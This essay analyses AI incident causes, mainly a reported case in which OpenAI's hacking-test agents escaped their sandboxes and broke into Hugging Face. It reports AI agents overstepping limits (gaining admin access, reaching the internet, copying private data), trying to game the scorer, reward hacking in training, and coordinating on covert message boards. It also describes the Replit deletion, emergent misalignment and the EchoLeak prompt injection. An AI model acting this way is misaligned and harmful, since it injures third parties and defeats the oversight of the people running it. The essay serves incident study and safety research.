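The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to capture hidden data. OpenAI ran the agents in *sandboxes*, closed computing environments that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from each other. It had switched off several of the safeguards in its commercial products so that it could measure what the models could do without them. But the agents had to install software, so the sandboxes shared an internal service for that purpose.

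| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run left a note on the shared service asking for a missing file. Other agents soon used the service as a message board. |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through the service. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. |
| June 26 | Agents gained administrator access to the service. |
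| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| July 4 to 6 | Agents' heavy use crashed the service. Responders discovered the takeover and rebuilt the service. |
| July 7 to 8 | OpenAI resumed testing. Agents reached the internet again and set up new message boards. |
| July 10 | An agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them. |
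| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face and copied private data and code. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. |
| July 19 to 20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led its responders to the connection. |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role. |

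The two companies made the connection partly by luck. While investigating the July 19 alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its intruder. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

### The decision not to stop the test

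OpenAI's report gives no reason for the advice of June 27. The responders had more evidence than the alert alone. They had found that the agents were exchanging messages and using the shared service to reach other parts of the network, which the sandboxes were meant to prevent. This evidence weakens a possible defence of the advice, which is that an alert about probing could look like the test working normally, because agents in a hacking test are expected to probe computers. Outsiders don't know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had rightly ignored.

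Metz and Stone emphasize in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that another team had seen much the same thing a month earlier. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". As with the memo about stuck valves before Three Mile Island, somebody in the company knew about the problem, but the people who could have acted didn't know about it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

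In July, OpenAI fixed the fault it had found, as the Therac-25's manufacturer had done. It blocked the known routes out of the sandboxes and resumed testing on July 7, but agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8.

The sandboxes mattered so much because OpenAI had removed other protections, assuming the isolation would hold. Uber had similarly left one operator to catch whatever its software missed. In WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objects to blaming the models, saying, "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". He is right about the safeguards but wrong to say that the AI followed its instructions, which allowed agents to use only the specified weakness.

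On June 27 the monitoring tool raised an alert and people looked into it, but they didn't stop the test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore overstates the failure when he calls the incident "a total lack of oversight" in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*. The decision not to stop the test may have been a case of normalization of deviance, since the agents had been misusing the service for weeks without obvious harm, but OpenAI has not published enough about the decision to show whether staff had come to regard the misuse as normal.

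On July 20, OpenAI shut down ExploitGym, and on July 25 it stopped using the research model that had done most of the damage. It now requires stronger isolation for risky tests, with two separate layers of network controls. It has also expanded the software system that checks agents' reasoning for signs of cheating or escape. OpenAI says the expanded system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI designed it knowing what had happened, and an earlier alert had not been enough.

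A new rule for the people who receive the alerts may matter more. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas on the evening before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove that the booster would fail. OpenAI may also have become more willing to stop. In September it paused training of its most advanced models a day after disclosing that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

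### Why the agents wanted to get into Hugging Face

About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

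Wijk and colleagues inferred the agents' motives mainly from the agents' *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. Here, "believed" or "wanted" means that an agent wrote as if it believed or wanted something. Such text is useful evidence, but it may not fully explain the behaviour.

Many agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. OpenAI found 198 tasks, 22 percent of the 898 in the test, that no model had ever answered correctly. Its figure may be lower because agents had answered some impossible tasks in unintended ways. These 198 tasks made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult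 tasks without a safe exit" among its explanations.

The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks (within four hours, according to a separate summary of the findings by Greenblatt, 2026). They could have submitted these answers and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had got them. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the *scorer*, the program that marks their work, would check this. They spent days trying to get around the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

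OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the scorer was the main target. Both motives were common. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 mentioned reaching the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records. An AI model produced these counts, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully. If the investigators are right, hiding the answers better would not have been enough.

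Agents were also more likely to use the message board the longer OpenAI let them reason about a task. They often wrote that they did not have permission to hack Hugging Face, but this rarely stopped them. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quoted a passage about one agent that called the activity malicious and did not take part.

The agents' cooperation is harder to explain. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer, and agents pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. Many volunteers thought the scorer would reject them anyway, so they saw little to lose, but that does not explain why they wanted to help agents with different tasks.

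### Tracing the behaviour to training

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had rewarded the research model for similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got a good score. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website didn't let it set the time. It took control of the computer and changed the time, and training rewarded that too.

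Cheating of the first kind became more common over the training runs that led to the research model, and tampering of the second kind increased during at least one of them. In the run OpenAI examined, the rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this behavior spread from legitimate training in which agents worked together through an official tool.

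The research model had also been training while agents had the unauthorized message board and internet access. If these helped agents earn rewards, OpenAI may have helped teach the model the behaviour it later showed at Hugging Face by leaving them in place after May. OpenAI has not established how large this effect was.

The explanation is believable, but the evidence for it consists of examples and trends. OpenAI does not report retraining the model without these rewards to see whether the behaviour disappeared. It has identified kinds of training that probably contributed, but has not shown which were necessary. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz says that nobody knows how to fix the training.

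Engineers may be able to partly fix a problem without fully explaining it, as Arup did when it steadied the Millennium Bridge while misunderstanding why people made it sway. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models attacked systems outside the test less than one percent as often when they had the instructions and software that customers use. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face.

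Researchers had known about the general problem, *reward hacking*, for at least a decade. A model does this when it earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend, and OpenAI cites its own early work on it. According to Mowshowitz, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6 percent of the time. For two earlier OpenAI models, the most common way of cheating was to attack a system other than the target.

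Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that the attack followed from training agents to succeed at tasks, and that the forecast *AI 2027* predicted this type of behaviour. The blog's author helped write that forecast, so he has some interest in its success. But one of the three investigators called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" and a major warning shot in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

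The scale of the cooperation seems to have been new. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking somebody without authorization. But OpenAI could have contained the test without predicting this, because it had already seen in May that agents given impossible tasks would attack whatever they could reach. The break-in was a process failure, although the reasons for the cooperation are still partly unknown.

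### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then asked them back twice and gave them much more data. They spent six days on site in all. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had handled the incident. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

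OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. The investigators acknowledge that, while drafting and editing, they considered whether companies would invite outsiders in again. The NTSB does not have this concern when it investigates airlines, because it does not need their invitation.

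The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they could not rule that out.

OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, which acted as a stop rule agreed in advance. The period excluded the escape in May and the events of June 18, when, according to Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, an OpenAI agent got into a public website for statistics on Medicare, the country's health insurance scheme. His government said the agent had not accessed personal information, but he complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models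 Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company had notified dozens of affected organizations by late September.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first treated the break-in mainly as a security issue, but the wider review led it to see the break-in as a result of models using unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks. Investigators looking only for security flaws would have had no reason to study how the models were trained.

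METR wants companies to track such incidents and investigate the root causes of the worst ones, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It also wants the investigators to be able to run the models and analyse the training data. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

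With that access, investigators could give the research model impossible tasks with and without a way to report them as impossible, or compare versions of it from before and after a suspect part of its training. Without it, outsiders have to trust the company's account of the training. Companies will probably object that such access would expose trade secrets and dangerous models. The LessWrong reader asks for access and editorial independence like the NTSB's, and thinks the law should require them for severe incidents if companies refuse.

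### The same failure at other companies

Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations during tests. According to ABC News, Anthropic's models broke into three organizations, Meta's into one and Google's into three. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that had let its model reach the internet. In the Google cases, which date from May, Gemini guessed passwords in one and found login details in a public repository in the other two.

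The similar breaches at four companies within a few months were not all independent, so they do not by themselves show the recurrence that Downer expects of epistemic accidents. One outside firm, Irregular, was running the tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google, and its spokesperson said that Meta's case involved a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. A single badly prepared environment may therefore explain more than one of the incidents. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to find flaws in the company's own sandbox to get out.

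The companies may have believed that a small gap in a test's isolation was tolerable because models could not do much with it. OpenAI says its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". That belief may have been reasonable when models were weaker, but by July OpenAI had seen its agents escape.

The tests that Irregular ran lacked a more basic precaution. Somebody should have checked that each hacking test was cut off from the internet before starting it, which requires no new theory about AI. Secrecy may also have made a repeat more likely. Google confirmed its three cases only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, so until then other companies could not use them as a reason to check their own tests.

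A shared contractor cannot explain everything, because the AI Security Institute found some cheating in every model it tested, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which tried to cheat 7.8 percent of the time. The companies' training methods probably contribute, since they all reward models for completing tasks. Better sandboxes would not change what the models learn, and researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

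## Whether AI incidents are typically of one kind

The Tempe crash, the chatbot faults of 2025 and the break-ins of 2026 were all wholly or mainly process failures. But people investigated these cases unusually closely, and a few famous incidents may not resemble the rest. Finding out what is typical requires a large collection of incidents sorted by cause. Several large collections exist, and researchers have begun to sort them, but not yet in a way that establishes which kind of failure is typical.

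Some would say that AI incidents don't need sorting. Nobody can yet derive a neural network's behaviour from its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, so perhaps nobody ever knows the mechanism of an AI failure beforehand, and every AI incident is a mechanism gap.

### What the databases contain

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection. Its editors take submissions from anyone, and an entry needs only an alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) says the database had 1,366 incidents in March 2026, based on 5,499 reports.

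The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor that automatically groups news stories into events. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), language models sort these events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could have), and unrelated news. Because so many harms go unreported, even a database that counts some incidents too generously probably undercounts most kinds of harm.

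Both collections depend on the press. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the collections lack the records an investigator would need, such as logs of what an AI agent read and did before it failed. The companies that run the systems miss incidents too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of commercial AI services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. It also notes that older high-risk industries have widely used systems for collecting near misses, while AI does not.

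AI incident databases are better at showing who was involved and what harm followed than at showing the cause. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines three of them into a set of 1,901 incidents. It codes each incident by type of risk and by the organizations that provided or deployed the system, among other things, but not by cause.

### Coding causes from the outside

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes an attempt to infer technical causes from public reports. An annotator first records the system's purpose, which the reports nearly always reveal, and then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with that purpose. The annotator uses those incidents and expert knowledge to judge how the system probably worked, then infers what probably went wrong, and marks each label "known" or "potential".

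Pittaras and McGregor had annotated 41 incidents, about 12 percent of the database at the time, and slightly over half of their labels were only "potential". The procedure also lets an early mistake spread, because old labels help determine new ones. The list contains only technical causes, such as unrepresentative data, so an annotator has no label for a company that ignored its testers. They planned to add other perspectives later. Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the database's classification schemes to all of its incidents.

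Ezell and colleagues propose sorting the causes of incidents involving AI agents into three kinds. *System factors* are features of the agent itself, such as its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model. *Contextual factors* are specific to the occasion, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a malicious web page. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person. These errors result from the other two kinds of cause.

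The paper applies the scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. The system factor was software that failed to filter the email, and the contextual factor was the email itself. The cognitive error may have been that Copilot didn't distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or that it distinguished them and obeyed anyway. It is unclear from the public information which happened, and the logs may be deleted before an investigator asks for them. Anthropic, for example, normally keeps its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days.

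Ezell and colleagues' scheme would improve on news reports if companies supplied the logs. But it has no level for supervision or for the organization, while the aviation scheme that partly inspired it has a separate level for each. An investigator who applied it to the ChatGPT update of April 2025 would find the reward signals, but not necessarily the managers who overruled the testers.

### Two sets of counts

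Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected reports of incidents involving AI agents from January 2025 to October 2026 and sorted 199 of them by cause. The right-hand column covers only the incidents that caused real-world harm.

| Cause | All 199 incidents | The 72 with real-world harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent followed instructions planted by someone else | 82 | 2 |
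| The agent could take drastic actions without a check | 27 | 21 |
| The agent went beyond its task | 27 | 10 |
| The agent acted on the wrong file, database, person or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Other causes | 38 | 16 |

Planted instructions are the largest cause in the middle column, at 41 percent, but account for under 3 percent of the right-hand column. Most of the difference comes from security researchers, who demonstrated 89 of the 199 incidents on commercial products, usually by planting instructions, a popular subject of research. In 62 of the 72 harmful incidents there was no attacker, and the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard.

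*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,331 incidents that harmed children or could have. It attributes 779 (59 percent) to human, organizational or contextual failures, 297 to misuse, 196 (about 15 percent) to the model or other technology, and 59 to the handling of private data.

Neither team asked whether anyone had understood the failure beforehand, so their findings don't prove that AI incidents are mostly process failures. A technical failure can already be familiar, and a chatbot used in an unsuitable setting can do something nobody has seen before.

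Both teams also gave each incident a single cause, the one closest to the harm or to the agent's decision. This rule set in advance where the search for causes would stop. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapon-detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure, although they noted that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. A coder with a different rule could have classified it as an organizational failure.

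The annotators did not agree closely enough to make the proportions firm. Jiao and colleagues' annotators scored 0.67 for the type of failure, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues call these findings provisional. Wang and colleagues had language models assign the labels. When another model relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the first labels, it chose the same cause for 55.

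Even what counts as one incident is uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether harm that one model causes to many people is one incident or many. The flattering version of ChatGPT could count as one incident or as millions, and the choice would change the proportion of incidents of each kind.

### The argument from opacity

If opacity settles the question, these difficulties do not matter. A mechanism gap requires only that nobody in the field understood the cause beforehand. When a network gives a harmful answer, the cause is a calculation using billions of weights, and nobody can predict the result by inspecting the weights.

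The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which training had effects its designers didn't intend. Betley and colleagues (2025) took language models that generally behaved well and trained them further on programming answers with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes their finding that the models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect, which Betley and colleagues call *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialized for programming.

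The comparison groups make the result harder to explain. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as educational. So the flawed code was not enough to cause the change, and something about the context in which the model produced it also mattered. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on programming tasks could also lead models to behave badly in other ways.

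Ezell and colleagues mention another training effect, in which penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide its undesirable behaviour. They also cite ChatGPT's flattery, whose cause was not obvious even to OpenAI.

An engineer could have read every line of the insecure code and still not have expected a model trained on it to become hostile in conversation. That is a gap in knowledge, comparable to the one exposed by the ice that broke loose in the fuel pipes of British Airways 38. But the argument from opacity is supposed to cover all AI incidents, and these experiments show only that some training effects are surprising.

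Applied consistently, the argument would also make the false alarm over the bag of chips a mechanism gap, because nobody could have derived it from the weights. Yet anyone who buys an image-recognition system should expect false alarms. As with metal fatigue, the answer depends on how precisely one describes the mechanism. A designer needs to know when a system is likely to do harm and how often, which takes much less detail than the full calculation. The argument would also benefit companies, since it would make all their failures unforeseeable.

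### The case that the hazards are familiar

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is not too novel for ordinary safety engineering. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They argue that people knew about the hazards behind most major disasters but did not act on them. In their view, AI developers are repeating six of the same mistakes: they misjudge risks, reward growth over caution, work in a constant rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and leave operators or users to take the blame.

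One AI failure can be explained without any knowledge of the model's weights. An American healthcare model selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients spent less on care than white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. The developers had worried about bias and still missed this. The fault was in the choice to predict costs, which a person could have questioned before anyone trained the model.

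Kroll and colleagues add that ordinary computer systems have always surprised their builders, and they regard unexpected behaviour in a poorly understood system as another such surprise. On one space shuttle mission, a crack turned a diode into a capacitor, and the control modules then got different readings from the same sensors. The example shows that such surprises also happen outside AI. It doesn't show that people knew about the hazard, and it even suggests that some failures have unfamiliar mechanisms.

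Their definition of an AI system makes it easier to argue that failures are organizational, because it includes staff, incentives, beliefs, and political and economic forces as well as the model and its data. Almost any failure of a system defined that broadly will have an organizational cause, and it may have an unknown technical one as well. They also draw mainly on disasters such as Challenger and Chernobyl, which followed a history of bad management, rather than accidents such as British Airways 38, which would have supported their thesis much less.

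Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Diane Vaughan's idea to AI companies and look for four conditions. *Production pressure* comes from competition among companies and between the United States and China. *False assurance* grows when a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, because people take this as proof that both the model and the tests are good. *Structural secrecy* means that the ordinary division of work keeps safety information from the people who make decisions. The fourth condition is a loss of independent oversight, since the companies write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety rules.

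The four conditions are easy to recognize in what companies have disclosed, but Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no conclusive evidence that deviance is becoming normal. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their policies, which might mean that standards are slipping or that organizations are learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest that a company is probably learning if it changes its rules after new safety information, and that deviance is probably becoming normal if it changes them after a competitor's move. They leave that comparison for future work. Their historical cases, which they chose because investigators had documented them well, show how such a drift happens but not how often it ends in disaster.

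Barkett and colleagues make an organizational case, but they also treat a gap in knowledge, the opacity of AI models, as part of the problem. Thiokol's engineers could measure how deeply gas had eroded an O-ring, but someone who sees a model behave oddly often can't tell whether the behaviour is a warning or normal variation, and may get used to it. Opacity can therefore encourage normalization of deviance. Barkett and colleagues want companies to fund research into how models work as a condition of safety.

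### Preventing what nobody can explain

AI developers might prevent incidents by learning patterns in a model's behaviour, much as Arup steadied the Millennium Bridge without correctly explaining why it swayed.

Wang and colleagues tested this possibility by rebuilding 96 of their incidents as 108 offline experiments. Nearly all came with a control, which kept the task and left out the hazard that the original report had blamed. The effect of the hazard is then

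effect = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to change nothing without permission. According to the report, the cause was that the agent's development work and the live site shared a database. In a rebuilt version of the incident, the agent has to fix a bug in a project whose tests erase live records when the agent runs them. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the hazard and in none of the 15 control sessions.

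Across all the experiments, the five current models in the main comparison caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 percent of sessions without it. Wang and colleagues then added a warning to the agent's tool output that named the hazard and its consequence. The warning reduced the harm for every model, to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the harm rate remained at 83 to 98 percent.

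These results are enough to justify keeping a company's live database away from an agent, and getting them didn't require interpreting any model weights. But they don't explain why a model misses the hazard in one session and identifies it in the next.

The experiments also covered the first step of the Hugging Face incident, in which agents with impossible tasks began to ask each other for help. Wang and colleagues gave 70 agents a job that half of them could not finish because they lacked a key. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 stuck agents posted requests on it. When the same line listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted, although the board was still running. In another run, 39 of 50 stuck agents messaged each other despite a rule against it. That run also had an extra sentence about scoring, so it doesn't show that the rule increased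 messaging. Removing the board is evidently a better precaution than forbidding its use.

Wang and colleagues knew what to vary because the incidents had already happened, but a developer trying to prevent the first incident of its kind has no report to start from.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) offer a partial remedy in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They put an upper limit on the *missing mass*, which is the chance that the next session will bring a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. A classic estimate of this chance, from 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 1,000 test sessions have produced 12 kinds of failure that occurred only once, then about 1.2 percent of future sessions should produce a new kind of failure.

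A developer who checks such an estimate repeatedly and stops testing when it looks good may be stopping on a lucky streak. If the chance of a new kind of failure is still 1 percent per session, the probability of 300 sessions in a row without one is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 percent. But a developer who keeps testing until such a run appears will eventually get one. Li and colleagues' method gives a limit that holds with high probability no matter how often the developer checks or when testing stops.

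The limit applies only if the test tasks resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and if the tests are independent of one another. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were influencing one another, so their sessions were not independent. Even if only one session in 10,000 brings a new kind of failure, a service with a million sessions a day will have about 100 such sessions daily. The method also doesn't predict what the new failure will be or how much damage it will do.

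### Materials that stay the same

Engineers have long relied on materials whose behaviour they could not explain. Designers could use nineteenth-century records of metal fatigue well before anyone could derive fatigue from the arrangement of atoms, because an alloy made to the same recipe behaves in much the same way ten years later.

Makers of language models replace them every few months, so experience with one version is an uncertain guide to the next. Wang and colleagues repeated 63 of their experiments with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It did harm in 12 percent of sessions, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the five earlier models on the same experiments, and it did not make five mistakes that at least four of the earlier models had made. 23 of the experiments produced the reported harm only in older or weaker models.

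These changes were mostly improvements, but the ChatGPT update shows that a new version can also be worse. The comparison with materials therefore supports relying on observed behaviour without an explanation only if the developer repeats the observations for each new version. Wang and colleagues report that rerunning their experiments costs between $0.54 and $47 per model, so cost is a poor reason not to repeat them.

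### Choosing to release an unpredictable system

A company that knows its model is unpredictable can still decide what the model may access. It can be criticised for giving the model a live database, or for testing it in a sandbox with a shared service, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular failure. The Therac-20's protective circuits worked whatever its software did. Similarly, the five models Wang and colleagues tested did no harm when the researchers required a user to approve an agent's actions or tracked where its data went. However, their simulated user approved only what the task called for, and a tired employee might approve everything.

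If pushed far enough, this reply would turn every AI accident into a process failure, because somebody always decided to release the system. But as Downer observes, all complex machines enter service with doubts outstanding. Boeing's engineers knew in a general way that they didn't know everything about fuel, and it would be absurd to call the Heathrow accident a process failure for that reason. An AI accident is a process failure only if the company had some reason to fear that sort of harm, or left out a precaution that was reasonable whatever the model might do.

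### Which incidents are still mechanism gaps

The table applies this standard to the main AI cases and to the emergent misalignment experiments.

| Case | What remained unexplained or unpredictable | What people knew beforehand | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | Why the software took a pedestrian for a vehicle | Pedestrians cross away from crosswalks. | Process failure |
| Flattering ChatGPT | How much flattery the new rewards would produce | Rewarding approval encourages flattery. | Process failure |
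| Faults in running Claude | Little, once engineers had found the faults | Servers and compilers go wrong. | Process failure |
| Replit deletion | Why a model notices a hazard only sometimes | An agent with access to live data can delete it. | Process failure |
| Hugging Face break-in | Why agents gave up their own tasks to help others | Agents had already escaped from the sandboxes. | Process failure |
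| Emergent misalignment | Why bad behaviour spread from narrow training | Nothing this specific | Mechanism gap, if it had caused an accident before 2025 |

Every real incident in the table, except perhaps the faults at Anthropic, had some opaque behaviour in or near it. In every case, people could have prevented or limited the harm without understanding that behaviour. Emergent misalignment is different, but Betley and colleagues found it in an experiment rather than an accident.

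Suppose that in 2024 a company had retrained a chatbot on flawed code, and the chatbot had then given a customer dangerous advice on an unrelated subject. It would have been hard to blame the company for not expecting this. The same accident in 2026 would be a case of unabsorbed knowledge, or a process failure if the company had read the research and ignored it. The published experiments give developers a reason to ask a retrained model some ordinary questions before releasing it, which they can do without knowing why the effect occurs.

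The cooperation among OpenAI's agents is the best remaining candidate from a real incident, though it explains only part of what happened. Wang and colleagues did not reproduce it. Their stuck agents asked for help, but none of the 233 agents that held keys opened the message board, so no agent had the chance to make a sacrifice for another. If OpenAI's agents had been kept properly apart, the cooperation would still be unexplained but would have done no damage.

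Clear mechanism gaps are hard to find among AI incidents, which is slightly odd because Downer's theory predicts more of them in highly innovative systems than in mature ones. This may be partly because outsiders rarely get the access needed to recognize one. Another reason may be that AI companies still omit simple precautions so often that their systems fail for familiar reasons first. Similarly, airlines began to lose aircraft to obscure properties of ice and metal after they had dealt with most of the simpler causes of crashes.
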